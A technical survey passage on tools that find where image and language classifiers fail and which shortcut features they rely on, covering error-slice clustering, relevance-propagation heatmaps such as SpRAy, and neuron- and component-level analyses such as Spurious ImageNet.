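On the Amazon reviews, the first spotlight highlighted reviews in Spanish, which the model, trained only on English sentences, consistently classified as negative. The reviews had no language labels, and the list of highest-loss reviews had shown mostly labelling mistakes. For a network that predicted gender from faces, the spotlights highlighted side views, young children, shadowed faces and black faces in poor lighting. On ImageNet, they grouped images from many classes, such as tools or dogs, that the model could tell apart from other things but not from each other. GEORGE can't return such a group because it never clusters across classes.

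The results were less clear on chest X-rays. Spotlight found images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both were also easy to notice among the highest-loss images. d'Eon and colleagues, who are not radiologists, could not tell whether the other spotlights had a medical theme.

### Drawing a boundary between right and wrong

Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes, as the multiaccuracy auditor in the previous section does, and to keep it simple enough for a person to interpret. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) presents Barlow, which uses a decision tree. The tree's inputs are features from a separate network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to images, because people find the features of such networks easier to recognise.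 For each class, Barlow keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the first model errs, and builds a tree at most three levels deep.

In one tree, for ImageNet photographs of purses, the target model was wrong on 30.9% of images overall. When feature 1456 was below 0.36, the error rate was 41.8%, and those images accounted for 64% of all errors on purses. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% on the remaining purses. Heatmaps and exaggerated versions of the images suggested that the feature was a buckle. In another tree, for images that the model called "Rhodesian ridgeback" (a breed of dog), the model was wrong on 20.9% of images overall and on 31.8% of those in which a feature resembling a dog collar was weak.

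Singla and colleagues distinguish relying on an irrelevant feature from giving a relevant one too much importance. Using a collar to identify a dog's breed would be a shortcut of the first kind, while relying too heavily on a buckle to identify a purse would be the second, since many purses have buckles. Barlow cannot tell these apart, so a person has to. Barlow ranks the branches of its trees by error rate times the share of all errors they contain, which gives the same order within a class as PlaneSpot's rule.

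In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) replace the tree with a flat boundary. For each class, they train a linear classifier (a support vector machine) to separate the target model's errors from its correct answers in CLIP's embedding space. The direction perpendicular to the boundary runs from easy examples to hard ones. If the boundary also separates errors from correct answers on held-out data, the mistakes follow a consistent pattern; otherwise, there may be no simple pattern to describe.

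The same direction can rank captions. Let r be the embedding of a general caption such as "a photo of a cat" and c that of a more specific one such as "a photo of a white cat on grass". The difference (c − r)/‖c − r‖ isolates what the extra words add, and the caption whose difference points furthest towards the errors is ranked hardest. For a weak classifier of small images, this method ranked white cats on grass as hard and brown cats as easy. Jain and colleagues then measured accuracy on the test images closest to each caption and found it lower for the hard captions. This check largely avoids the selection effect because they selected the images by similarity to a caption rather than by the classifier's mistakes. The main limitation is that one boundary per class captures only the most prominent failure, so if the classifier fails on cats both on grass and in the dark, a single direction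 cannot separate the two problems.

| Tool | Embedding | How errors enter the grouping | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Target model's own | Mainly afterwards, when measuring each cluster | Worst-performing cluster |
| Spotlight | Target model's own | Through the loss it maximises | Region found first |
| Barlow | A separate robust network's | As the outcome a tree predicts | Error rate × share of errors |
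| Domino | CLIP or similar | As labels and predictions in the mixture | Gap between labels and predictions |
| PlaneSpot | Target model's own, in two dimensions | As confidence, a third coordinate | Error rate × number of errors |
| Jain and colleagues | CLIP | As the two sides of a boundary | Examples furthest on the error side |

### Wrong for the same reason

All of these methods group examples largely by what their inputs have in common. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, want the mistakes in a slice to have the same cause. They imagine a hip-fracture detector that is moved to a new hospital, where it makes some mistakes because it relies on the signature of the first hospital's scanner and others because the training data did not represent certain types of patient. The X-rays may look much alike, but the two problems need different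 remedies.

Their tool, InfEmbed, looks for causes in the training data. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test example would change if one training example were removed and the model retrained. For a training example z′ and a test example z, the estimate is

I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss, meaning the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise the loss on z fastest, and H describes how the overall loss curves around the trained parameters. Computing this for every training example gives a long list of influences for each test example. Wang and colleagues call two mistakes wrong for the same reason if their lists are similar.

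With a million training images, each list would have a million entries. InfEmbed therefore approximates H⁻¹ and calculates a short vector for each example. The dot product of two vectors equals the approximate influence of one example on the other. Wang and colleagues prove that test examples with nearby vectors have similar lists. InfEmbed then clusters the vectors with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until they settle. A variant keeps splitting the data until it finds slices below a chosen accuracy and above a chosen size, so the user doesn't have to guess the number of slices.

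A simplified case shows what the grouping responds to. If only the model's last layer counts, and one ignores the correction for curvature, the similarity of two examples is

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) · xᵀx′,

where x is an example's embedding in that layer, y its true label written as zeros and ones, and p the predicted probabilities. Take two patients with collapsed lungs to whom the model gives a 10% chance of a collapsed lung. For each, y − p is (0.9, −0.9), and the first factor is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. Now compare one of them with a healthy patient to whom the model gives a 90% chance of a collapsed lung. The first factor is −1.62, so the two end up far apart even if their X-rays are almost identical. Domino achieves a similar separation with γ, which the user has to tune, whereas here it follows from the definition of influence.

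InfEmbed needs the training data and access to the model's internals, while Domino needs neither. The reason InfEmbed gives for a slice's errors is a pattern of influence from training examples, so a person still has to look at the images and work out what they share.

### Slices built from named concepts

CB-SLICE, by Konforti and colleagues, avoids part of this problem by working only on concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict concepts people can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" for a skin lesion, and then predict the diagnosis from those concepts alone. A user can overwrite a concept and see how the diagnosis changes.

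CB-SLICE starts from the validation examples that the target model misclassifies. For each concept, it calculates how much the predicted class probabilities would change if the concept were set to "absent" and then to "present", and averages the two changes, weighted by the model's predicted probability for the concept. It keeps the concepts with the largest average effect on the mistakes in each class, and fits a Gaussian mixture to the model's scores for them. Two extra terms in the objective favour slices whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. A slice might therefore consist of asymmetrical lesions that the model predicts to be symmetrical.

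To explain a slice, CB-SLICE overwrites concepts again and reports those that most change an example's membership of the slice. It prioritises slices whose members receive the same wrong diagnosis and have similar concept scores, and penalises very small slices.

Konforti and colleagues argue that slice descriptions from an outside model such as CLIP can mislead because they have no connection to how the target model reached its answer. CB-SLICE's explanations do have that connection, but the method needs a concept bottleneck model. Most existing models aren't of this type, and someone has to supply or generate the concepts before training. If the concept list doesn't include chest drains, CB-SLICE can't explain a slice by "no drain". The method also assumes that mistakes begin with mispredicted concepts, although the model's second stage could give the wrong diagnosis even when every concept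 is correct. Because CB-SLICE clusters only errors, someone has to check separately how often the model is right on similar examples.

### Buying a few labels

All the tools so far work without anyone saying which mistakes belong together. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, relax this condition. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it answered Montreal, which is wrong. Perhaps it tends to assume that colder places lie further north. A program could look for other questions that might fit the pattern, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris goes north or south, and have a person confirm whether the mistake is of the same kind. (GPT-5 answered "south", which is also wrong.)

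A person first marks a few examples as inside or outside the slice. A small classifier learns to predict membership from the language model's internal activations, and a query strategy selects the next example for the person to label. The classifier then retrains, and the cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, using activations from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took the slices from existing annotations, which marked, for example, comments that mention women or Christians and comments that drew "disagree" or "sad" reactions from readers. A few hundred labels were enough to recognise the identity slices accurately, probably because the comments in them share vocabulary. For some of the reaction slices, including "disagree" and "sad", a simple linear classifier improved little with fewer than 1,000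 labels.

On the "disagree" slice, a small neural network did best, reaching 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels (2% of the 12,504 available), but it needed careful tuning. The linear classifier reached 81.0% with 3,500 labels, and 83.0% with 1,000 labels when its inputs came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Choosing the comments the classifier was least sure about for labeling worked better than choosing comments at random or for variety.

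These percentages measure how often the classifier correctly judged whether a comment was in the slice, and they depend on the slice's size. If 80% of comments were outside it, answering "outside" every time would score 80%. The experiment also used slices that people had already defined, so it did not test whether the procedure can reveal a pattern nobody had noticed. It does show that a person who has noticed a pattern may need little effort to map its extent.

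### The choice of embedding

A tool can't separate two groups that its embedding places together. Sohoni and colleagues saw a large effect of this on celebrity portraits, where the model did badly on blond men. When GEORGE used the target model's own embeddings, blond men made up only 14% of the images in the cluster that best matched them. With embeddings from BiT, a network pretrained on a large image collection, they made up 93%. But on the other datasets GEORGE did better overall with the target model's own embeddings, and Sohoni and colleagues had no automatic way to choose between the two.

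There are reasons to use either the target model's embeddings or those of an outside model. Jain and colleagues avoid the target model's embeddings because the model may have memorised its few unusual training examples. If it memorised the handful of older women in its training data, it may embed new photographs of older women quite differently, and they won't form a group. Eyuboglu and colleagues also generally found more of their known slices with outside embeddings, though the advantage was much smaller when the fault was a shortcut. The smaller advantage makes sense, because a model that relies on a shortcut, such as a drain, has to represent it somewhere.

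d'Eon and colleagues raise a difficulty specific to shortcuts. Suppose a model classifies birds by their background, and its embeddings describe the background but hardly the bird. Waterbirds on land, which it gets wrong, will then sit among the far more numerous landbirds on land, which it gets right. The average loss in that region is low, so Spotlight may pass over it. Clustering within each class gets around the problem, since the waterbirds on land only have to be separated from waterbirds on water. For shortcuts, even cruder methods can work. In tests by Eyuboglu and colleagues, simply sorting examples by true label and predicted label beat Domino's mixture model at finding this type of slice.

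### Where a model fails, and why

A failing slice usually has several possible explanations. Jain and colleagues applied their method to a model that detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Among X-rays without effusion, those on the error side of the boundary were darker and blurrier than usual. About 60% of them were "AP" images, taken from the front, compared with 38% of all X-rays in the class. The published percentages imply that the model was wrong on about 18% of the AP images and 9% of the others.

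Jain and colleagues suggest that the model may be using the position of the X-ray as a sign of illness, which would be a shortcut. Hospitals usually take AP images when a patient is too sick to stand. But AP images are less clear, so they may simply be harder to classify, or the patients may have other conditions that resemble effusion. Any of these three explanations would lead to more errors on AP images, and clustering the errors cannot distinguish between them. Singla and colleagues describe their own analysis as correlational for the same reason, and name causal tests as the next step.

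Influence and concepts narrow the possibilities somewhat, but these methods too can only analyse mistakes that are in the data. If the hospital in the chest-drain example has no X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs, Domino has no gap between labels and predictions to rank, and Jain and colleagues' method has no mistakes to place on one side of its boundary. GEORGE doesn't need errors to form clusters, but it can't form a cluster of collapsed lungs without drains when the data contains none.

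## Evidence from attributions: grouping explanations by strategy

Attribution methods produce heatmaps for correct predictions as well as mistakes, so they can expose a shortcut even when there are no errors to cluster, as in the chest-drain example. But a thousand images give a thousand heatmaps, and someone has to look through them all for odd ones. Several tools therefore group similar heatmaps so a person can examine a handful of groups instead.

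### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Many of these tools use heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed as a way to divide a classifier's output among single pixels. In a linear model this division is easy. Each input contributes its value times its weight, and the contributions plus a constant add up to the output. As Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues explain in *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* (2019), LRP generalises this to models that are not linear. If f(x) is the network's score for a class and R_p is the relevance of pixel p, then

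Σ_p R_p = f(x).

This is the conservation rule. To satisfy it, LRP starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron j hands its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j,

where z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, typically i's activation times the weight of the connection.

Suppose a tiny network scores X-rays for a collapsed lung using two inputs, the brightness of a drain (2) and the visibility of the lung's edge (1). Two neurons combine these inputs.

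| | From the drain | From the lung edge | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 |

The output gives neuron 1 a weight of 2 and neuron 2 a weight of 1, so the score is 8 + 2 = 10. In the backward pass, neuron 1 receives a relevance of 8 and neuron 2 receives 2. Three quarters of neuron 1's activation came from the drain, so it passes 6 to the drain and 2 to the lung edge. Neuron 2 passes 1 to each. The drain ends up with 7 and the lung edge with 3, which add up to the score of 10.

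An older kind of heatmap shows the gradient, which is how much the score would change if an input changed slightly. In this network, one extra unit of drain adds 3.5 to the score and one extra unit of lung edge adds 3. The two gradients are therefore almost equal, although the drain accounts for 70% of this particular score. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al.) reports a similar difference in a network that played the video game Breakout. LRP highlighted the ball, while the gradient highlighted the area around it, where a ball would have changed the network's output most.

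The conservation rule allows more than one heatmap because some contributions are negative. If a neuron receives +3 and −1, its activation is 2. If its relevance is also 2, the formula above assigns 3 and −1 to the inputs. Another common version treats positive and negative contributions separately and can assign 4 and −2. Both pairs add up to 2, but the second gives a heatmap with stronger contrasts.

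### A source tag on horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes small patches of a photograph, summarises these descriptions over the whole picture and over parts of it, and feeds the summary to a linear model. The second was a neural network trained on ImageNet and then adapted to the 20 classes. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right images above the wrong ones, was almost the same on horses: 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

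The network's heatmaps were bright on the horse and its rider, but for some photographs the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest in the bottom left corner, on a small tag naming the source of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the data and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse images, which came from the same horse-themed website. The benchmark had been in use for years, but no one had reported the tags.

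They then removed the tag from a horse image that the Fisher vector classifier had previously got right. The classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. They also pasted the tag into the corner of a picture of a sports car on a meadow, and the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The heatmap had suggested that the classifier relied on the tag, but these edits are much stronger evidence that it did.

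The same classifier recognised boats by the water in the lower part of the picture. The boats themselves often counted as evidence against the boat class, because they hid some of the water. Given a shipwreck on land, the classifier predicted "aeroplane", whereas for the network the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat.

Because relevance scores can be added together, such habits can be measured over a whole class. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside an object's bounding box by the average inside it. The ratio was generally much higher for the Fisher vector classifier, especially on boats and aeroplanes. This method needs annotated boxes, but it doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular feature beforehand. A high ratio shows only that something in the surroundings matters, so someone still has to find out what.

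### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues had found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which they describe as laborious and costly. Their tool for whole datasets, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), has five steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size, such as 20 × 20 cells, by adding up the relevance in each cell. This makes photographs of different shapes comparable and speeds up the rest.
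3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and apply spectral clustering to the resulting web of links.
4. Use the "eigengap" to judge how many separate groups there are.
5. Look at the images and heatmaps in each group.

Spectral clustering records the links in a matrix W, whose entry for two heatmaps is 1 if they are linked and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, D, lists the number of links each heatmap has on its diagonal. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W, and its number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them.

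For example, take four heatmaps, with the first linked to the second and the third to the fourth. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros mean there are two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the second heatmap to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one is exactly zero, but the large jump after the second, called the eigengap, indicates two groups that are almost separate. An ordinary clustering algorithm then uses the eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a group. For the photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

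For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The four groups corresponded to four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag in an upright photograph
- detecting hurdles and other parts of a riding competition
- detecting a source tag in a wide photograph.

The photographs and the neural network's heatmaps each formed a single connected group instead, so clustering the raw images would not have revealed the tag.

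It helps to look at heatmaps as well as success rates, because a classifier may detect horses more often when hurdles are present without relying on the hurdles. Both classifiers did better on photographs with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier appeared to use the hurdles themselves. The network's heatmaps were bright on the horses and the riders' knees, and not on the hurdles.

### Padding around aeroplanes

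The horse tag was already known when Lapuschkin and colleagues ran SpRAy, so finding it again mainly confirmed that the tool worked. Their aeroplane result was new, as they had previously inspected the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and found no shortcut of this kind. But SpRAy found unusually large eigengaps for "aeroplane", and one small group of heatmaps showed relevance along the top and bottom edges of the picture.

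The cause was the padding the researchers had added to each photograph, because the network accepts only square images. They padded by repeating the pixels at the border, which usually adds strips of plain blue to a photograph of an aeroplane in flight. The network had learned to treat plain strips as evidence for an aeroplane.

To test this explanation, they made the photographs square in five other ways: mirroring the picture at its edges, cropping it, or padding it with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. On aeroplane photographs, all five lowered the average score for "aeroplane", noise the most and sky blue the least. On photographs of other things, sky-blue padding raised the score, and strips above and below the picture raised it more than strips at the sides. These results are consistent with a network that uses smooth sky at the top and bottom of a picture as evidence for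 "aeroplane".

Most of the network's relevance for aeroplanes still lay on the aeroplanes, and the ratio of outside to inside relevance was low, so the network did not depend mainly on the padding. It had picked up the feature, in the terms of Neuhaus and colleagues, but these tests do not show that plain strips alone could trigger the class. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn, however, that a camera pointed at an empty sky might produce many false alarms.

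### Ranking a thousand classes

Reading eigenvalues by eye is feasible for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, automated this step by giving each class a separability score, which is high when its heatmaps fall into tight groups that lie far apart. They compute it with Fisher discriminant analysis, which in one dimension amounts to comparing

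Σ_k (μ_k − μ)² with Σ_k Σ_{i in k} (x_i − μ_k)²,

where x_i is the position of heatmap i after spectral clustering, μ_k is the centre of group k and μ is the overall centre. Four heatmaps at positions 0, 1, 9 and 10 form two groups for which the first sum is 40.5 and the second is 1. For positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 2 and 1. The first class would rank far above the second. Anders and colleagues average the score over several clusterings, so that the ranking does not depend on one choice of the number of groups.

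The groups revealed features that nobody had named in advance. "Laptop" ranked highest, and its most distinctive group contained near-copies of one computer-generated picture of a laptop lid on a white background, with different designs printed on the lid. Other groups revealed a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, a grey border and watermark on pictures of mountain bikes, Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons, and the heads of shop mannequins wearing stoles.

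To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues inspected the 20 highest-ranked classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judged which ones contained a suspicious feature. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good predictor of a suspicious feature. Among the random and lowest-ranked classes, the score did little better than chance, and some of the lowest-ranked classes also contained suspicious features. The ranking is therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but a low score does not rule out a suspicious feature. The judgments were also subjective, as the researchers acknowledge, and were made by the people who designed the score.

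A distinctive group isn't always a shortcut either. For "swimming trunks", the two groups that contributed most to the score showed ordinary swimming trunks. The third-ranked of the 32 groups showed bare male torsos, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not count as evidence for them. A program that reported only the most distinctive group would have flagged ordinary trunks and missed the torsos.

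Anders and colleagues also tried to find a shortcut without heatmaps. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and applied a method that looks for images with unusual activations inside the network. It picked out the patched aeroplanes barely better than chance. When the researchers instead put the patch on pictures of other things and mislabelled them as aeroplanes, the same method found them perfectly. A patched aeroplane still looks like an aeroplane in every other way, so it does not stand out. The method examines only the direction in which activations vary most, so a more thorough search of the embeddings might still find the shortcut.

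### Methods that need a named suspect

SpRAy doesn't need group labels or a suspected feature, so it counts as discovery as defined here. Two newer methods give more specific results, but only about an attribute that someone has already named and labelled.

The first is OSCAR, from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025). It is designed partly for cues that people cannot see. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't say which features reveal it. Looking at heatmaps one by one helps little in such cases.

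OSCAR compares three models: the target model, such as a detector of Alzheimer's disease; a model trained for the same task on data balanced by sex; and a model that predicts sex. For each model, OSCAR divides every image into regions and ranks them by average attribution, then produces a single ranking from each region's median rank over the test set. If the target model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the sex predictor's more than the task alone would explain.

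A partial correlation measures that excess. Suppose the target model's ranking has a correlation of 0.6 with the sex predictor's. If their correlations with the balanced model's ranking are 0.8 and 0.75, the partial correlation is zero, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and the balanced model accounts for all the agreement. If those two correlations are only 0.5 and 0.4, the partial correlation is about 0.5, which would be evidence of a shortcut. OSCAR tests the result for significance and maps the regions responsible.

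In experiments on celebrity portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans, Achara and colleagues found that the correlations varied with how strongly the attribute and the label were associated in the training data, and that they could distinguish a shortcut confined to one region from one spread over the image. This evidence is still correlational, because two models can use the same region for different reasons.

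OSCAR produces a single map per dataset, which may hide a cue that appears in different places in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the three-way comparison separately for each image. One map shows the regions where the target model agrees with the attribute predictor, and another shows where it agrees with the balanced model. A clustering algorithm then sorts these pairs of maps into "shortcut groups".

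Across five datasets, including chest X-rays and skin lesions, the groups had different spatial patterns and error rates. An auditor could use group membership to pick out a set of images that contained a large proportion of the target model's errors. However, the maps also mark a region as agreement when both models give it less attention than expected, so a marked region is not always one that the target model relied on.

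Achara and colleagues state that their method describes shortcuts tied to known sensitive attributes, although their title uses the word "discovery". An auditor who has not thought of hospital tags cannot train a model to predict them.

| Method | What someone must supply | What remains to be found |
|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | A class to examine | Recurring patterns in its heatmaps |
| SpRAy as extended by Anders and colleagues | A labelled dataset | Which classes to inspect, and their patterns |
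| OSCAR | A suspected attribute, with labels | Whether the target model relies on it, and where |
| Spatial shortcut groups | A suspected attribute, with labels | The different places where the cue appears |

### Cues without a location

A heatmap is most useful when the shortcut occupies its own part of the image, like a tag in a corner, but many cues don't. Delzer and Bender worked with microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, one set with a pink cast and the other more purple. If most of the cancer samples come from one hospital, a model can learn the colour. Because the colour covers the tissue, the relevance falls on the same pixels as the signs of cancer. Blur causes the same problem because it covers the whole image, so the heatmap has no single bright spot.

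In another of their datasets, a model has to classify ovarian follicles by maturity. The correct sign is the number of cell layers, but mature follicles also tend to be larger, so a heatmap that is bright over the follicle is consistent with either rule. Even a cue with a clear location can be ambiguous. All of their portraits had a watermark, and only its opacity was related to the label. A heatmap could highlight the watermark, but someone would have to compare many portraits to notice that the opacity mattered.

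SpRAy has the same weakness, because it groups heatmaps by where the relevance lies. The heatmaps that highlighted the horse tag formed two groups, presumably because the tag fell in different cells in upright and wide photographs. A cue that could appear anywhere would leave no common pattern on a 20 × 20 grid.

One remedy is to compute the attributions for a deeper layer of the network, where different neurons may respond to colour and to shape even if both occupy the same pixels. Anders and colleagues found that the laptop and mountain bike groups separated best at the pixel level, and the swimming trunks groups at an intermediate layer. Nobody can view such attributions as an ordinary heatmap, so a person has to work out what the images in each group have in common. The right layer also differs between cues. Even with a choice of layers, Delzer and Bender could not get usable group labels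 from SpRAy on several of their datasets.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction to specific regions of specific training images. They report that this revealed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attribution had missed. The method resembles the influence functions behind InfEmbed, but also indicates which part of a training image mattered.

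A cue that stands out in the heatmaps may have little effect on the model's accuracy. Anders and colleagues pasted some of the features they had found into every image of a validation set. The pattern from the jigsaw puzzle class made accuracy collapse, but the garbage truck watermark, which had formed its own group in the heatmaps, changed it only slightly.

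## Evidence from internal features and weights

Two cues that overlap in a heatmap may still activate different neurons. In many image classifiers, the last step computes each class score by multiplying the activation of each neuron in the final hidden layer by a fixed weight for that class and adding up the results. An auditor can therefore calculate how much each neuron contributed to a class score, although someone still has to work out what the neuron responds to.

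### One neuron at a time

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) used this approach to survey part of ImageNet. The network was robust, like those Barlow uses, and had 2,048 neurons in its final hidden layer. For each class, Singla and Feizi scored every neuron by multiplying its average activation on images the network assigned to that class by its weight for the class, then kept the five highest-scoring neurons. Barlow instead picks neurons that predict errors, so it can miss a shortcut that leads to correct answers.

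Five crowd workers examined each of 1,160 neurons, five for each of 232 classes. They saw the five images that activated the neuron most, their heatmaps, and versions of the images altered to activate it further. By majority vote, the workers judged that 160 of the neurons responded to a separate object or the background instead of the class object. These spurious features came from 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five neurons were spurious.

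Singla and Feizi then used the heatmaps to add light noise to particular regions of images and tested other models on them. An ordinary network recognised 95.4% of images of drakes (male ducks). Noise over any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise over parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. The network used the water, but the test does not show that it would classify an image of water without a duck as a drake.

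### Neural PCA

Single neurons are awkward units for a survey because several may respond to the same thing. Neuhaus and colleagues found that three of the top five neurons for "badger" had the same five most activating images. For "groom", four of the five neurons responded to nearly the same scene, yet the crowd workers had labelled three of those four spurious and one a genuine part of the class.

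Neuhaus and colleagues therefore look for combinations of neurons that vary together within a class. Let φ(x) be the final hidden layer's activations for image x, and w_k the weights for class k. Their method, neural PCA, first multiplies the two element by element:

ψ_k(x) = w_k ⊙ φ(x).

The class score f_k(x) is the sum of the entries of ψ_k(x) plus a constant b_k. The method then applies principal component analysis to the training images of class k alone. If ψ̄_k is their average, the components v_1, v_2, … are the eigenvectors of

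C = Σ_s (ψ_k(x_s) − ψ̄_k)(ψ_k(x_s) − ψ̄_k)ᵀ,

where s runs over those images. The contribution of component l to the score is

α_l(x) = ⟨1, v_l⟩ · ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩,

where ⟨1, v_l⟩ is the sum of the component's entries. The class score is then exactly

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + ⟨1, ψ̄_k⟩ + b_k.

Suppose a network has two neurons, whose weighted activations average 4 and 3 on hummingbird images, and b_k is zero. The components are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). A new image has weighted activations of 6 and 4, so its score is 10. It differs from the average by (2, 1), which is 2 units along the first component and 1 along the second. The entries of the components add up to 1.4 and 0.2, so the components contribute 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 to the score. Adding these to the average score of 7 gives 10. If the images with the highest values along the first component all show a bird feeder,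 the feeder probably accounts for most of the 2.8.

A real network has as many components as neurons, too many to inspect for every class. Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variance in each class. For each one, they slightly changed a plain grey image to maximize α_l. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to the class. If an image shows a feeder with no bird, and the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feature is probably harmful. Generating these images requires a robust network, since an ordinary one would produce meaningless noise.

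A machine-learning researcher then reviewed the ten components for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five most activating training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly fell outside the class object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours total. The researcher marked 337 components, and a second person checked them and rejected 15, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

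### The feature without the object

To test these features on real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the 9 million images in OpenImages by each component's contribution and looked for images that contained the feature but not the object. Graffiti without a freight car made the robust network predict "freight car", and leaves without a koala made it predict "koala". Three ordinary classifiers made the same mistakes. They conclude that such features come mainly from the training set rather than from the peculiarities of one network.

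The images also show that a feature's name can be only approximate. For "hummingbird", many of the top-ranked images contained red flowers instead of feeders. OpenImages has few images of hummingbird feeders, and parts of these feeders look like flowers.

Spurious ImageNet, the resulting test set, has 75 images for each of 100 features, one per class. For each image, two people had to agree that it contained the feature and not the object, and at least two of four classifiers had to predict the class. A model's score is an AUROC, here the probability that it rates a random genuine image of the class higher than a random image of the feature alone. The table gives the average over the 100 classes for some of the tested models, all from 2023 or earlier. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

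| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 2 billion image–text pairs | 88.2% | 0.912 |
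| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 |

More accurate models were generally less affected by the spurious features, but accuracy doesn't reliably predict this. ResNet-101 is slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 but much more affected. Larger training sets helped, possibly because ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the features, including bird feeders and flags.

A model with a high AUROC can still misclassify many images, because AUROC measures only how the images' scores rank. One ConvNeXt-L model had an AUROC of 0.93 for "quill", where the spurious feature is handwriting, but still classified over 70% of the quill-free images as quills. For "puck", a model with an AUROC of 0.69 got every image wrong. Neuhaus and colleagues explain that the puck is often tiny or missing even in the real puck images, so the model has learned to recognise ice hockey players and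 the edge of the rink.

These error rates are inflated because the images had to fool at least two classifiers to be included. In a smaller check that avoids this problem, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten images each of feeders, canal-side buildings and US flags without filtering them by any model's predictions. The robust network classified six of the feeders as hummingbirds, eight of the buildings as gondolas and seven of the flags as flagpoles. When they removed the positive contribution of the spurious components from the class scores, these counts fell to three, four and zero. The components therefore accounted for many of these errors, though not all of them for feeders and buildings.

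### Sparse autoencoders on classifiers

Neural PCA can't find more components than there are neurons, but a network may represent more features than that. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes the hypothesis, known as superposition, that networks store features as overlapping directions, which would explain why one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It rewrites an embedding x as

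x ≈ x̂ = Σ_i a_i v_i + b,

with many more directions v_i than x has entries, but with only a few of the activations a_i above zero for any one input. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |a_i|, where λ sets the penalty for using many features at once.

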